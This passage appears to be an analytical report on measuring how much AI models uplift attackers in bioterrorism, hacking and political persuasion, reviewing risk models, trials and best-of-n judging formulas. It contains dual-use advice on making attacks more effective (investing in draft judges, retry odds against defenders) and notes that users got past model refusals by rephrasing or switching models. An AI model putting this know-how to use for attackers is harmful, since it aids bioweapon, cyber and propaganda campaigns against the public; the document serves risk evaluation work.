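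*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or a very small group causes an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people able to cause one, the share who would try and the chance that an attempt spreads. In the scenario with AI, an extra 10% of science graduates can do the laboratory work and the AI also helps with planning, which raises the annual probability from 0.15% to 1.0%. The number of capable people grows about elevenfold, but the risk grows only about sevenfold, because Righetti thinks most of the added people are much less likely to try than trained biologists.

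The 90% range around the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, so its lower end equals the central estimate without AI. Six subject specialists and five forecasters with strong track records gave similar answers, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. But they answered while reviewing Righetti's analysis, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Experts also have a mixed record on such questions. Righetti cites two analyses of nuclear terrorism that used similar models and reached very different conclusions.

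The same problem arises with cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models built using the approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The models estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. For one model, of ransomware attacks, nine specialists estimated how these quantities would change as AI solved harder test problems. They disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about the chance of success. Some of that difference may be mathematical, because a probability can't exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no such upper limit. One specialist's estimate for an attacker with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the specialist had overlooked the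 baseline.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their model's exact numbers for decisions, and Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model". Both groups still think such models are better than leaving the guesses unstated, as people do when they judge a danger directly from a test result. A reader who finds the Active Site trial reassuring has assumed that few attackers would persist much longer than its eight weeks, or that persistence wouldn't help them. A reader alarmed that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a test network for $168 has assumed that enough people want to do so and that money or skill was stopping them. If researchers publish their guesses as numbers, others can see exactly where they disagree.

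In a thesis, Zhang applies the same reasoning to attacker profiles and proposes a public register where evaluators would file a dated profile before they know the results, much as medical researchers file their analysis plans. Evaluators could still choose different attackers, but they could no longer make that choice to suit the results.

This reply is convincing about decisions but less so about measurements. The success rates in the Active Site trial are facts about 153 people and don't depend on any assumption about terrorists. Guesswork is needed only to draw conclusions about risk from them. Published guesses can also mislead, since people tend to repeat a figure like 1.0% without its range.

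A study that counts attackers still has to choose how to test the AI. Murray and colleagues measure AI ability by the hardest problem an AI can solve in a single-sample test. An attacker who retries could do better, so their models have the same weakness as the test.

### Which inputs researchers could measure

Trials could supply part of the time-cost curve if researchers reported when participants succeeded, not only whether they did. The six days that AI saved on cell culture in the Active Site trial are one such measurement. But the trial's 156 hours amount to about four weeks of full-time work. In the worked example, one-month attempts produce only 15% of the expected successes without AI, so a trial of that length would measure the least important part of the curve. Longer trials with fewer participants might be more informative about the curve, though they would give a less precise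 average.

Computing costs are easier to measure because evaluators can report what they spent on each attempt. Safeguard testers can record how long it takes to evade a safeguard, though developers would have to repeat the measurement as evasion methods spread.

Records of past attacks give some evidence about persistence. Zhang's thesis uses a study of American terrorism cases between 1980 and 2016, of which 272 had usable dates. About 5% involved less than a day of planning, a fifth took ten days or less, and 98% took under three years. The thesis inconsistently gives 95 days as both the 75th percentile and the median, so either a quarter or half of the plots took longer than three months. In a model where most of the risk comes from persistent attackers, that difference could change the risk estimate by a factor of two.

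For hacking, the thesis uses the time between an intruder's entry and their discovery, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. About 12% of intruders stayed for more than six months. This time depends on how slow the defenders are as well as how patient the attackers are, and it leaves out all the work before the break-in. Zhang treats both sets of data as rough proxies. Neither is likely to include many people who planned an attack and quietly gave up, and these are the people an AI system might have kept going.

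Of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000 in today's prices. This supports running tests with modest attacker budgets, though rare groups may have far more. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's prices on its sarin programme.

The number of people who would attempt a biological attack is the hardest input to measure. Righetti estimates that about 0.3 per million people who have doctorates in laboratory biology and are capable of an attack would try in a given year. Even if all of the roughly 150,000 people with such doctorates were capable, there would be one attempt every 22 years, which is too rare to check the estimate against experience.

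## How much retrying gains when success is hard to recognise

Advocates of average scores and advocates of large budgets disagree most directly about retrying. An attacker who has made a hundred attempts still has to know which one to use. Someone breaking into a computer system usually knows, because they can see whether they got in. A propagandist with a hundred leaflets has to guess, and a bad guess loses most of the benefit of the extra ninety-nine.

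### Why a weak judge limits the gain

Suppose a model writes n drafts from the same prompt. Let Q be a draft's true persuasiveness, meaning the percentage of readers it would win over in a very large test. Across drafts, Q has an average μ and a standard deviation σ, or "spread". A judge, which can be a person or a model, scores every draft. If J is that score on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true persuasiveness, then

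Q = μ + ρσJ + error

The error is whatever the judge misses. It averages zero at every value of J, so picking the draft with the highest J does not favour drafts with a large error or a small one. The expected gain over an average draft is therefore

gain = ρ × σ × mₙ

Here mₙ is the average size of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. (The 0.85 also appeared in the correction for luck in the propaganda experiment.)

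With a spread of 5 percentage points, the gains are:

| Drafts | Perfect judge (ρ = 1) | Weak judge (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 3.8 points |

A perfect judge gains more from three drafts than the weak judge gains from a hundred. The weak judge would need several million drafts to match what the perfect judge gets from ten. An attacker who wants better leaflets should therefore usually spend money on judging drafts before paying for more of them.

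The formula assumes that persuasiveness and the judge's scores follow bell curves, that the drafts are independent, and that the judge is as accurate about exceptional drafts as about ordinary ones. The last assumption is the most doubtful. A judge that favours long leaflets might choose reasonably well among ten drafts if longer ones tend to contain more arguments. Among ten thousand, it might pick one that is long without containing more arguments, and the formula would then overstate the gain from very large numbers of drafts.

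A spread of five points is also probably too large for political messages. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 advertisements that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. The average ad shifted voting intentions by 2.3 points in the 2018 races for Congress and other lower offices, 1.2 points in the equivalent 2020 races, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. After allowing for sampling error, the paper estimated the spread of the true effects at 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively.

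With a spread of 1.5 points, choosing among ten ads would gain 2.3 points with a perfect judge, doubling the average effect, but only 0.7 points with the weak one. With the presidential race's spread, the gains would be about 0.5 points with the perfect judge and 0.1 with the weak one. These ads came from 51 campaigns, so ten drafts by one model from one prompt might differ even less. But voting intentions are harder to shift than opinions on an unfamiliar issue, where the spread could be larger.

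A survey is a judge too, and its correlation can be calculated. If s is the standard error of each draft's score, then

ρ = σ ÷ √(σ² + s²)

With about 390 readers per draft, the standard error is 2.5 points. The survey's correlation with true persuasiveness is 0.89 if the spread between drafts is 5 points, 0.51 if it is 1.5 and 0.12 if it is 0.3. A correlation of 0.9 with a spread of 1.5 points would require around 4,700 readers per draft, or 47,000 for ten drafts.

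Large campaigns can afford tests like that. Hewitt and colleagues found in simulations that it can be worth spending more than 10% of an advertising budget on experiments, because even a small improvement in an ad is valuable when millions of people see it. Campaigns also have few other ways to tell which ads will work. Common theories, such as attacking the opponent or using testimonials, predicted the results poorly, and features that helped in 2018 often failed in 2020. A covert operation with a small audience would gain less from the same survey, since testing costs the same however few people see the message.

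### A trained judge in political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far of a judge in persuasion. Its lead researcher also led the later contest between AI and debaters. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to AI models about political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

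The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as the judge, using 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, to predict how much a conversation would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third, and the participant saw only the one the judge rated highest. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, so 12 candidates per turn meant roughly 84 drafts per participant.

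The gain was 2.32 points for two open models, which anyone can download, on top of an average effect of 7.3 points without the judge. For frontier models, the most capable ones that companies then offered, the gain averaged 0.63 points on top of 9.8. The supplement by Hackenburg and colleagues gives the effect of each model, in points relative to the control group:

| Model | Candidates per reply | Without judge | With judge | Gain |
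|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

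The second experiment found no gain for the companies' models (−0.08 points), while the third found a gain of 0.80. These results don't really conflict, because the second had far fewer participants talking to those models and its margin of error ran from a loss of 1.05 points to a gain of 0.88, which includes the third's result. Going from 12 to 20 candidates explains little of the difference, because it raises mₙ by only about 15%.

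Llama 3.1 8B can run on a laptop, and the judge made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build very persuasive systems. Little computing power is enough, but building the judge first requires tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions are measured before and after. An attacker who couldn't collect these would have to steal or borrow a judge, or use a worse one.

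Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies' models gained less because their replies are more consistent, which leaves the judge less to choose from (a smaller σ in the formula). The GPT-3.5 results fit this explanation. It was already an old model and still gained nothing, so the companies' training may matter more than how capable a model is. But ρ may also have fallen, because a judge can learn to reject a weak model's rambling reply without being able to tell which of two fluent replies will work better.

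If we treat each conversation as a single choice, the product ρσ is roughly 2.32 ÷ 1.63, or 1.4 points, for the open models and 0.80 ÷ 1.87, or 0.4 points, for the frontier models in the third experiment. This is a drop of about 70%, but the experiments can't separate its two causes. Researchers could separate them by randomly sending some participants the reply that the judge rated highest and others the one it rated lowest. If people responded equally to both, either the replies were equally persuasive or the judge couldn't tell which was more persuasive, and testing individual replies on large audiences would show which explanation was right.

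The difference matters for forecasting. If strong models' replies are all about equally persuasive, no judge will help an attacker much, but if the judge failed to pick out the more persuasive replies, a better one could still lead to large gains.

The second experiment also trained the open models on 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. In the hacking experiment by Wei and colleagues, 33 successful attempts were enough to improve a model. One likely reason for the difference is that a successful hack shows that the method worked, while a person who changes their mind after a conversation may have been easy to persuade, or may have answered a little differently the second time for no particular reason.

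### A better prompt compared with more drafts

In the same experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight instructions. The simplest told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. An instruction to provide new facts and evidence did 2.29 points better, almost exactly as much as the judge added to the open models. In the third experiment, which used only companies' models, the same instruction added 2.81 points and the judge added 0.80. A paragraph of instructions that cost almost nothing to use therefore added more than three times as much there as generating 20 candidates for every reply.

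However, the researchers had to compare eight instructions across thousands of conversations to find that paragraph, and several of the instructions didn't help or made the models worse. An instruction to listen first and draw out the person's views did 1.53 points worse than the simple prompt, though a propagandist guessing from theory might well have chosen it. But an attacker needs to find a good prompt only once and can then use it in every conversation, while a judge has to assess every reply. Now that the result is public, other people don't need to run the experiment.

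A prompt's advantage might not carry over to other subjects. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* warns that a design choice that helps on average can have little effect in one application and the opposite effect in another. The information prompt did beat the simple prompt in all four sets of conversations, but the storytelling prompt beat the simple prompt in two and trailed it in two.

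The judge may work partly as the information prompt does, by increasing the number of checkable claims. The replies it chose for the open models contained 1.15 more of them per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim is associated with about 0.30 points of persuasion, so the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The judge must have selected for other qualities too, unless claims persuade more when a judge picks them. It also cut the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

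The 0.63-point average probably understates the gain for an attacker who combines these methods. Hackenburg and colleagues call the judge's measured gain "likely a lower bound" because it compared only replies generated from the same prompt, and choosing across prompts would have given it more variety. They also looked for the best combination of model, prompt, training and personal information about the participant. The most promising combinations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They predicted each conversation's result from other conversations before selecting the best, to avoid mistaking luck for persuasiveness.

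### Can people pick the persuasive draft?

Most propagandists don't have a trained judge, and many can't survey thousands of readers. They would read the drafts and choose. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues tested this kind of curation in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. GPT-3 wrote 50 messages in favour of a public smoking ban. The researchers gave 300 people five of them each and asked them to pick the one most likely to persuade. Other participants read a chosen message, a random one from the 50, a message by a human writer, or an unrelated text. A second experiment did the same for an assault weapons ban.

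| Comparison, on a 0 to 100 scale of support | Smoking ban | Assault weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| Random AI message against unrelated text | +3.62 | +1.81 |
| Chosen AI message against unrelated text | +5.04 | +2.35 |
| Chosen against random AI message | +1.45 | +0.52 |

Neither difference between chosen and random messages was statistically significant. Combined, they showed a gain of 0.94 points (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 1.88, p = 0.052), so choosing probably helped a little. A gain of 0.94 points would have made the messages around a third more persuasive, which would justify the effort of reading five short texts.

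The result doesn't show how good the choosers were. For five drafts, mₙ is 1.16, so a gain of 0.94 implies that ρσ was about 0.8 points. The correlation ρ was about 0.5, which is quite good, if the messages had a spread σ of 1.5 points, but below 0.2 if the spread was 5 points. Bai and colleagues can't tell how large the spread was, because in the smoking experiment only about six people in the random-message group read each message.

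Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, found that professionals are mostly no better than the public at predicting which messages will persuade. They measured the effects of 172 campaign messages on 21 issues and asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict them. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that both groups did barely better than chance. Practitioners with more experience or expertise in the issue did no better than the others.

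*Politicizing mask-wearing* provides some evidence to the contrary. Academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects of messages about face masks more accurately than laypeople did, and the forecasts correlated somewhat with the results. But the study covered only seven messages, and every group overestimated their effects.

Asking many people to rate the drafts may not solve the problem either. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people rated many short messages about COVID-19, and researchers then tested how four of them affected what people intended to do. All four worked better than no message, but none consistently beat an ordinary public health message. One looked promising at first, but when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later, they found no significant effect. An attacker who stopped after the first test would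 have chosen a message that may have been no better than the standard one.

A persuader gets more feedback from a conversation than from a leaflet, but people seem to misinterpret that feedback. Combs used two field experiments in which Americans discussed politics with anonymous partners by text message, and found that how much people thought they had influenced their partner was unrelated to how much they actually had.

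The small gain in the GPT-3 experiments and professionals' poor predictions may be compatible, because people can probably spot a clear failure even if they can't rank competent drafts. Editors have already removed the clear failures from campaign messages. GPT-3's raw output still included some, such as the two articles in Goldstein and colleagues' experiment that never made the intended argument.

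A study could test this by asking editors and AI judges to rank fifty drafts from one current model, then measuring each draft's effect on a large audience. This would give σ and ρ directly, which anyone could use to calculate the gain from any number of drafts. The design would resemble that of Broockman and colleagues, with a model's drafts in place of campaign messages. Until someone runs such a study, researchers who report best-of-n results for persuasion should at least say who or what judged the drafts.

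### A target that reacts

In hacking, judging whether an attempt succeeded is rarely difficult. Gaining access is a verifier, a reliable test of success, so the correlation ρ is practically 1. The attacker is limited by whether the target allows another attempt.

Wei and colleagues call a target stateful if it retains the effects of earlier attempts and the attacker can't reset it. A login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords is stateful, but a program the attacker has copied to their own computer isn't, because they can start again as often as they like. Wei and colleagues set the number of attempts to one for stateful targets. Many real targets fall between these cases, since a failed attempt may or may not alert the defenders.

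A simple formula covers the range. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the campaign with probability d, for example because the defenders shut the attacker out. If S is the chance of eventual success, the attacker either succeeds at once or fails, survives and faces the same situation again:

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives

S = p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

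| Chance of success per attempt | d = 0 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 100% | 9% | 2% | 1% |

The odds of eventual success are the odds of success in one attempt divided by d, the share of failures that end the campaign. If half of all failures end the campaign, retrying doubles the odds. If one in ten does, retrying multiplies them by ten. Pass@k assumes that d is 0, and a single-sample test gives the right answer when d is 1, so much of the disagreement about which test to use for hacking is about the value of d.

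The first row roughly matches a 2026 case in which the first version of Claude Mythos Preview took over an AISI practice network in 3 of 10 attempts. That network had no defenders, so an attacker could have kept trying until it succeeded. Against defenders who had a 50% chance of ending the attack after each failure, the same model would have succeeded a little under half the time, even if they made each attempt no harder.

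The formula treats every target as equally difficult. Suppose attempts succeed 60% of the time against half of the targets and never against the other half. The average success rate is still 30%, but the attacker can succeed against at most half of the targets, even with unlimited attempts. With d at 0.5, the attacker succeeds against 37.5% of them, compared with 46% in the table. Evaluators should therefore report success rates for each task, because an average can make retrying look more useful than it is.

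Attackers and defenders can also change p and d. An attacker who learns from each failure raises p, and a defender who repairs the weakness lowers it. Wei and colleagues point out that attackers can study a target, build an imitation of it and practise there before making any real attempt. Money spent on this preparation still raises the chance of success. And if any of ten similar companies would do as a victim, being shut out of one matters little. With a 30% chance at each and one attempt per company, the attacker would get into at least one about 97% of the time.

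To estimate d realistically, evaluators would need to run the same attacks against networks with active defenders, carry the effects of each failure over to the next attempt, and record how often a failure got the attacker shut out. They can't get this estimate from a practice network where alarms have no consequences. Readers would learn more from p and d for each task than from any single value of pass@k. The estimate of d would apply only to the defenders tested, so evaluators would have to repeat the test with a weak security team and a strong one.

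### Slow feedback in the laboratory

In laboratory work, an attempt can take days or weeks, which limits how many a person can make, and a novice may not realise that an attempt has failed. Participants in the Active Site trial could retry as often as they liked, but they had only eight weeks and mostly had to judge their own samples.

An unnoticed failure affects retrying in the same way as getting caught, because a person who thinks a step has worked doesn't repeat it. So the formula for hacking also applies here, with d as the probability that a failure goes unnoticed. The time available sets a limit of k attempts, and the chance of success becomes

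S × (1 − [(1 − p)(1 − d)]ᵏ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 10% chance of completing a step on each attempt.

| Failures that go unnoticed | Four attempts | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 57% |
| One in ten | 30% | 43% |
| Half | 17% | 18% |

Doubling the novice's time is a large advantage if they notice every failure, but almost no advantage if they miss half of them. Extending a trial from eight weeks to sixteen might therefore change the result a lot or hardly at all, depending on how often participants notice their failures, which success rates don't measure. The example overstates the harm of missing a failure, because a person will often discover it at a later step and go back, losing weeks rather than the whole project.

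The table also suggests that an AI model could provide uplift just by helping people notice their failures. If a model cut the share of failures that go unnoticed (d) from 50% to 10%, without making anyone better at the work itself, the chance of success over four attempts would rise from 17% to 30%. It is uncertain whether models can do this for novices. Many participants in the Active Site trial never showed the models a picture of their work, and the models were often wrong about the harder tasks. A model that wrongly reassured people would increase d and lower their chance of success.

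Measuring this would add little to the cost of a trial in which assessors already examine the samples. Before telling participants the verdict, researchers could ask them whether they thought the sample had passed and how confident they were. They could also record how long each failed attempt took and what the person did next. Comparing the answers of people with and without AI would show whether the AI had made them better judges of their own work, and whether another eight weeks would probably have helped.

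## Whether the human adds to the model or holds it back

People working with an AI model often do worse than the model alone, even though they could match it by copying its answers and beat it by catching its mistakes. One of the researchers behind a large review of the evidence told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better". People who can't tell which answers are right reject some good ones, or they ask the wrong question and never see the good answer.

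A misuse study that tests the model alone may therefore overstate what a novice would get from it, while a trial with novices may understate what an attacker could achieve by simply following the model's instructions.

### Novices who scored below the models they were using

Over two months, Zhang and colleagues gave ten people from fields such as English, film and psychology six sets of written and multiple-choice biology questions. Each person alternated between tasks with AI and tasks with only web search, and so served as their own control. Another 47 people with science or technical backgrounds and some programming knowledge worked on two sets of coding and design tasks. Most did a single task, either with or without AI.

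Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for most of the multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest design task. People with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude, and compare their answers. When the models worked alone on the multiple-choice sets, they got each question in a single prompt, with no follow-up. Experts could use any resource except AI and their colleagues.

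| Task set | Novice, web only | Novice with AI | AI alone | Expert, web only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | – | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | – | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench, on practical research skills | – | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) | – |
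| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) | – |
| Coding task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

AI improved the novices' scores on seven of the eight sets. But on most sets, the best model scored higher alone than novices did with several models to choose from. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored almost twice as high as the novices, even though it had one prompt and they had up to 90 minutes.

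Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, is the main exception. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on less structured tasks, but the evidence is thin. The study used 18 of the exam's questions, so the scores of 27.8% and 21.1% represent five and about four right answers. A few participants also found some of the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early.

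The long virology task was the only test on which AI didn't help. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which left less for the AI to find. Novices with AI still beat the average model, but two of the four models refused most of the requests, and each refusal counted as zero, which lowered the models' average. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or switch to another model, which contributes to an attack even though it takes no knowledge of biology.

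Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The comparison was uneven because the novices had plenty of time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. No expert had AI, so the study can't show how much a model would help someone better at spotting its mistakes.

### What the headline figure means

Zhang and colleagues summarise their results by saying that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate. The figure is actually an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the odds ratio compares the odds with and without AI:

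odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is accuracy with AI and p₀ is accuracy without it. After adjustment for variation in the data, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly 3.5 times as high. The odds ratio is fairly close to this ratio of accuracies because most answers were wrong in both conditions. If novices had started at 40%, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to about 73%, less than double.

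The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. If accuracy without AI is 5%, this corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with AI. The gain is large in relative terms and almost certainly real, but novices with AI still got more than 80% of answers wrong.

The test format helps explain the low starting point. On three of the sets, people had to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. With five statements, a random guess is right one time in 32, or about 3%. The novices who scored 5.1% on the virology test with web search were therefore doing little better than guessing, and from a score that low, even a small gain produces a large ratio.

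All the results on the six written sets come from ten people. Their hundreds of answers make the average for those ten fairly precise, but they can't show how much another ten people would differ.

The comparison with the best model has a different weakness, because Zhang and colleagues identified that model after seeing the scores, whereas a user has to choose in advance. If five equally good models each answered 40 questions and would each get half right in the long run, the top score would be about nine points too high on average, or somewhat less if the models all found the same questions hard. Subtracting nine points from the best model's 49.2% on the molecular biology test still leaves it far ahead of the novices. On LAB-Bench, which had only 28 questions, a similar correction would remove more than half of the best model's lead. On the pathogen test, where the available comparison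 is with the average model, people with AI scored practically the same as AI alone.

### Did they trust the models too little?

Zhang and colleagues think the novices probably relied on the models less than they should have. In their notes, 83% of the novices described checking what a model had told them, and 52% were unsure which model to believe. Participants who deferred more to the models also tended to do better.

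A person who looks over a model's answers can do two things to its score. They can correct mistakes and they can spoil right answers. If a is the model's accuracy, k is the share of right answers that the person keeps, and r is the share of wrong answers that the person replaces with right ones, then

accuracy of the person with AI = a × k + (1 − a) × r

Take somebody who keeps 90% of the right answers and fixes 30% of the wrong ones:

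| Model alone | Person with the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 points |

The person has the same skill in every row. They help a weak model and hold back a strong one, because a strong model makes fewer mistakes for them to correct and gives more right answers for them to get wrong by overriding it. An evaluator who found last year that people improved on the model can't assume that they still do.

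On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. If the novices had seen all of that model's answers, they must have rejected about half of the right ones, or more than half if they corrected any of the wrong ones. But they may not have seen them all, because they spread their questions over many models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro handling a third of the messages, and some probably asked about only part of a problem instead of pasting in the whole problem. Too little trust in the models explains only the right answers that novices saw and rejected. The researchers' software logged nearly all the conversations, so someone could count these cases in the logs.

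The link between deference and better scores is also hard to interpret. People may defer most readily when several models agree, and models are more likely to agree on easier questions. If so, easier questions would explain both the deference and the better scores.

The figures from the participants' notes need caution as well. An AI model labelled the notes, and it recorded refusals by AI for 22% of the control group, who had no AI. The percentages for people with AI fit a total of 77, more than the 57 people in the whole study, so the analysis probably counts some people more than once. The widely quoted finding that 89.6% had no difficulty with safeguards comes from the same labels. It means that their notes didn't mention any difficulty.

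The novices' ratings of their own answers are better evidence that they were poor judges. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. They also had little chance to improve, because the study's staff didn't have the answers to most of the questions and couldn't have told participants which ones they got right. After two months of using these models, a participant might still not have known when to believe them.

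Whether attackers do better by trusting the model depends on what developers do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving plausible wrong answers to dangerous questions might deter attackers better than refusing, and Scale Labs, which led the study, repeats the suggestion in its summary. The study did not compare the two experimentally. If developers adopted the idea, the most trusting attackers would become the most likely to fail, and checking the model's answers, which lowered these novices' scores, would start to help. Honest researchers would get wrong answers too, unless the developer could tell them apart from attackers.

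### Chatbot users and agents on the same hacking tasks

In hacking, people can see when an answer doesn't work, so they should be less likely to throw out a good one, but they still have to carry out the attack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps leading to a complete attack. Half had access to leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

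AI made little detectable difference to whether people completed the chains. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with more technical skill. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more. If about half the participants were novices, the margin of error on the 18 points could be as wide as 22 points either way, and the margin on the difference between the two groups would be wider still.

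Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These results weren't statistically significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow people finish who would otherwise have given up, the comparison would understate how much time it saved.

The novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some basic skills and perhaps the motivation to carry on, rather than an equal boost at every step. The Active Site laboratory trial had a similar pattern, with more progress on intermediate steps than on completed sequences. A good start doesn't help an attacker who has only eight hours and still fails, but it could matter a great deal to one who has eight months and would otherwise give up on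 the first day. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

Refusals slowed people down more than they did in the biology study. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of that half, or one in five of all participants with AI, needed three or more follow-ups.

Counting steps instead of completions can reveal a smaller benefit. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied "script kiddies", low-skilled attackers who depend on other people's code. Their 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with code from mid-2025 models or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A separate comparison of the eight tasks also showed a benefit, but it wasn't statistically significant.

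Among people who worked both with and without AI, the weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the best ones. Some of that improvement may be due to chance. If the researchers classed people as weak because of one bad result without AI, those people would tend to do better the next time anyway.

Data from a hacking contest show the same tendency. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of 120 teams using AI agents under human oversight solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high overall but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI team. Teams chose whether to use AI, and keen and capable people may have been more likely to use it, which could explain some of these differences.

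Agents working without people have done far better than RAND's participants. AISI reported in 2026 that a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of its cyber ranges, which simulate a company network and an industrial control system. This gap can't be attributed solely to the people in RAND's trial holding their models back, because AISI's ranges were different from RAND's challenges and Mythos was newer than any model the participants had. Mythos could also use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, probably far more than a person would use by typing questions to a chatbot for eight hours.

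RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), removed one of these differences. It gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer by itself. With Sonnet and Opus 4.6, Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The operators used simple prompts that required no knowledge of hacking and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

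These were the same tasks that nearly everyone with a chatbot had failed, but the models were newer and the tools were different. A chatbot user has to copy each command into the computer, read what happens and describe it to the model. An agent does this itself and can make many more attempts in an hour. The people may have held the 2025 models back, or those models may have been too weak no matter who used them. To find out, researchers could run the 2025 models as agents on these challenges and give a new group of novices Claude Code. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another model had already made on a target, so at least one of the quick attempts had a head start.

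Even a capable agent may need a person to decide what to attack. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* describes research by two security companies in which agents did well when a person gave them a clear target, but much worse when they had to choose targets and set priorities themselves. A person with no technical skill could therefore add a lot to an attack just by choosing the target. A single challenge with a fixed goal can't measure this contribution, because the evaluator has already chosen the target.

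### A hundred experiments on people and AI

Like biology novices, other people often do worse than the AI they use. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They put the results on one scale using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The tasks were harmless, such as classifying images or spotting fake reviews.

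| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
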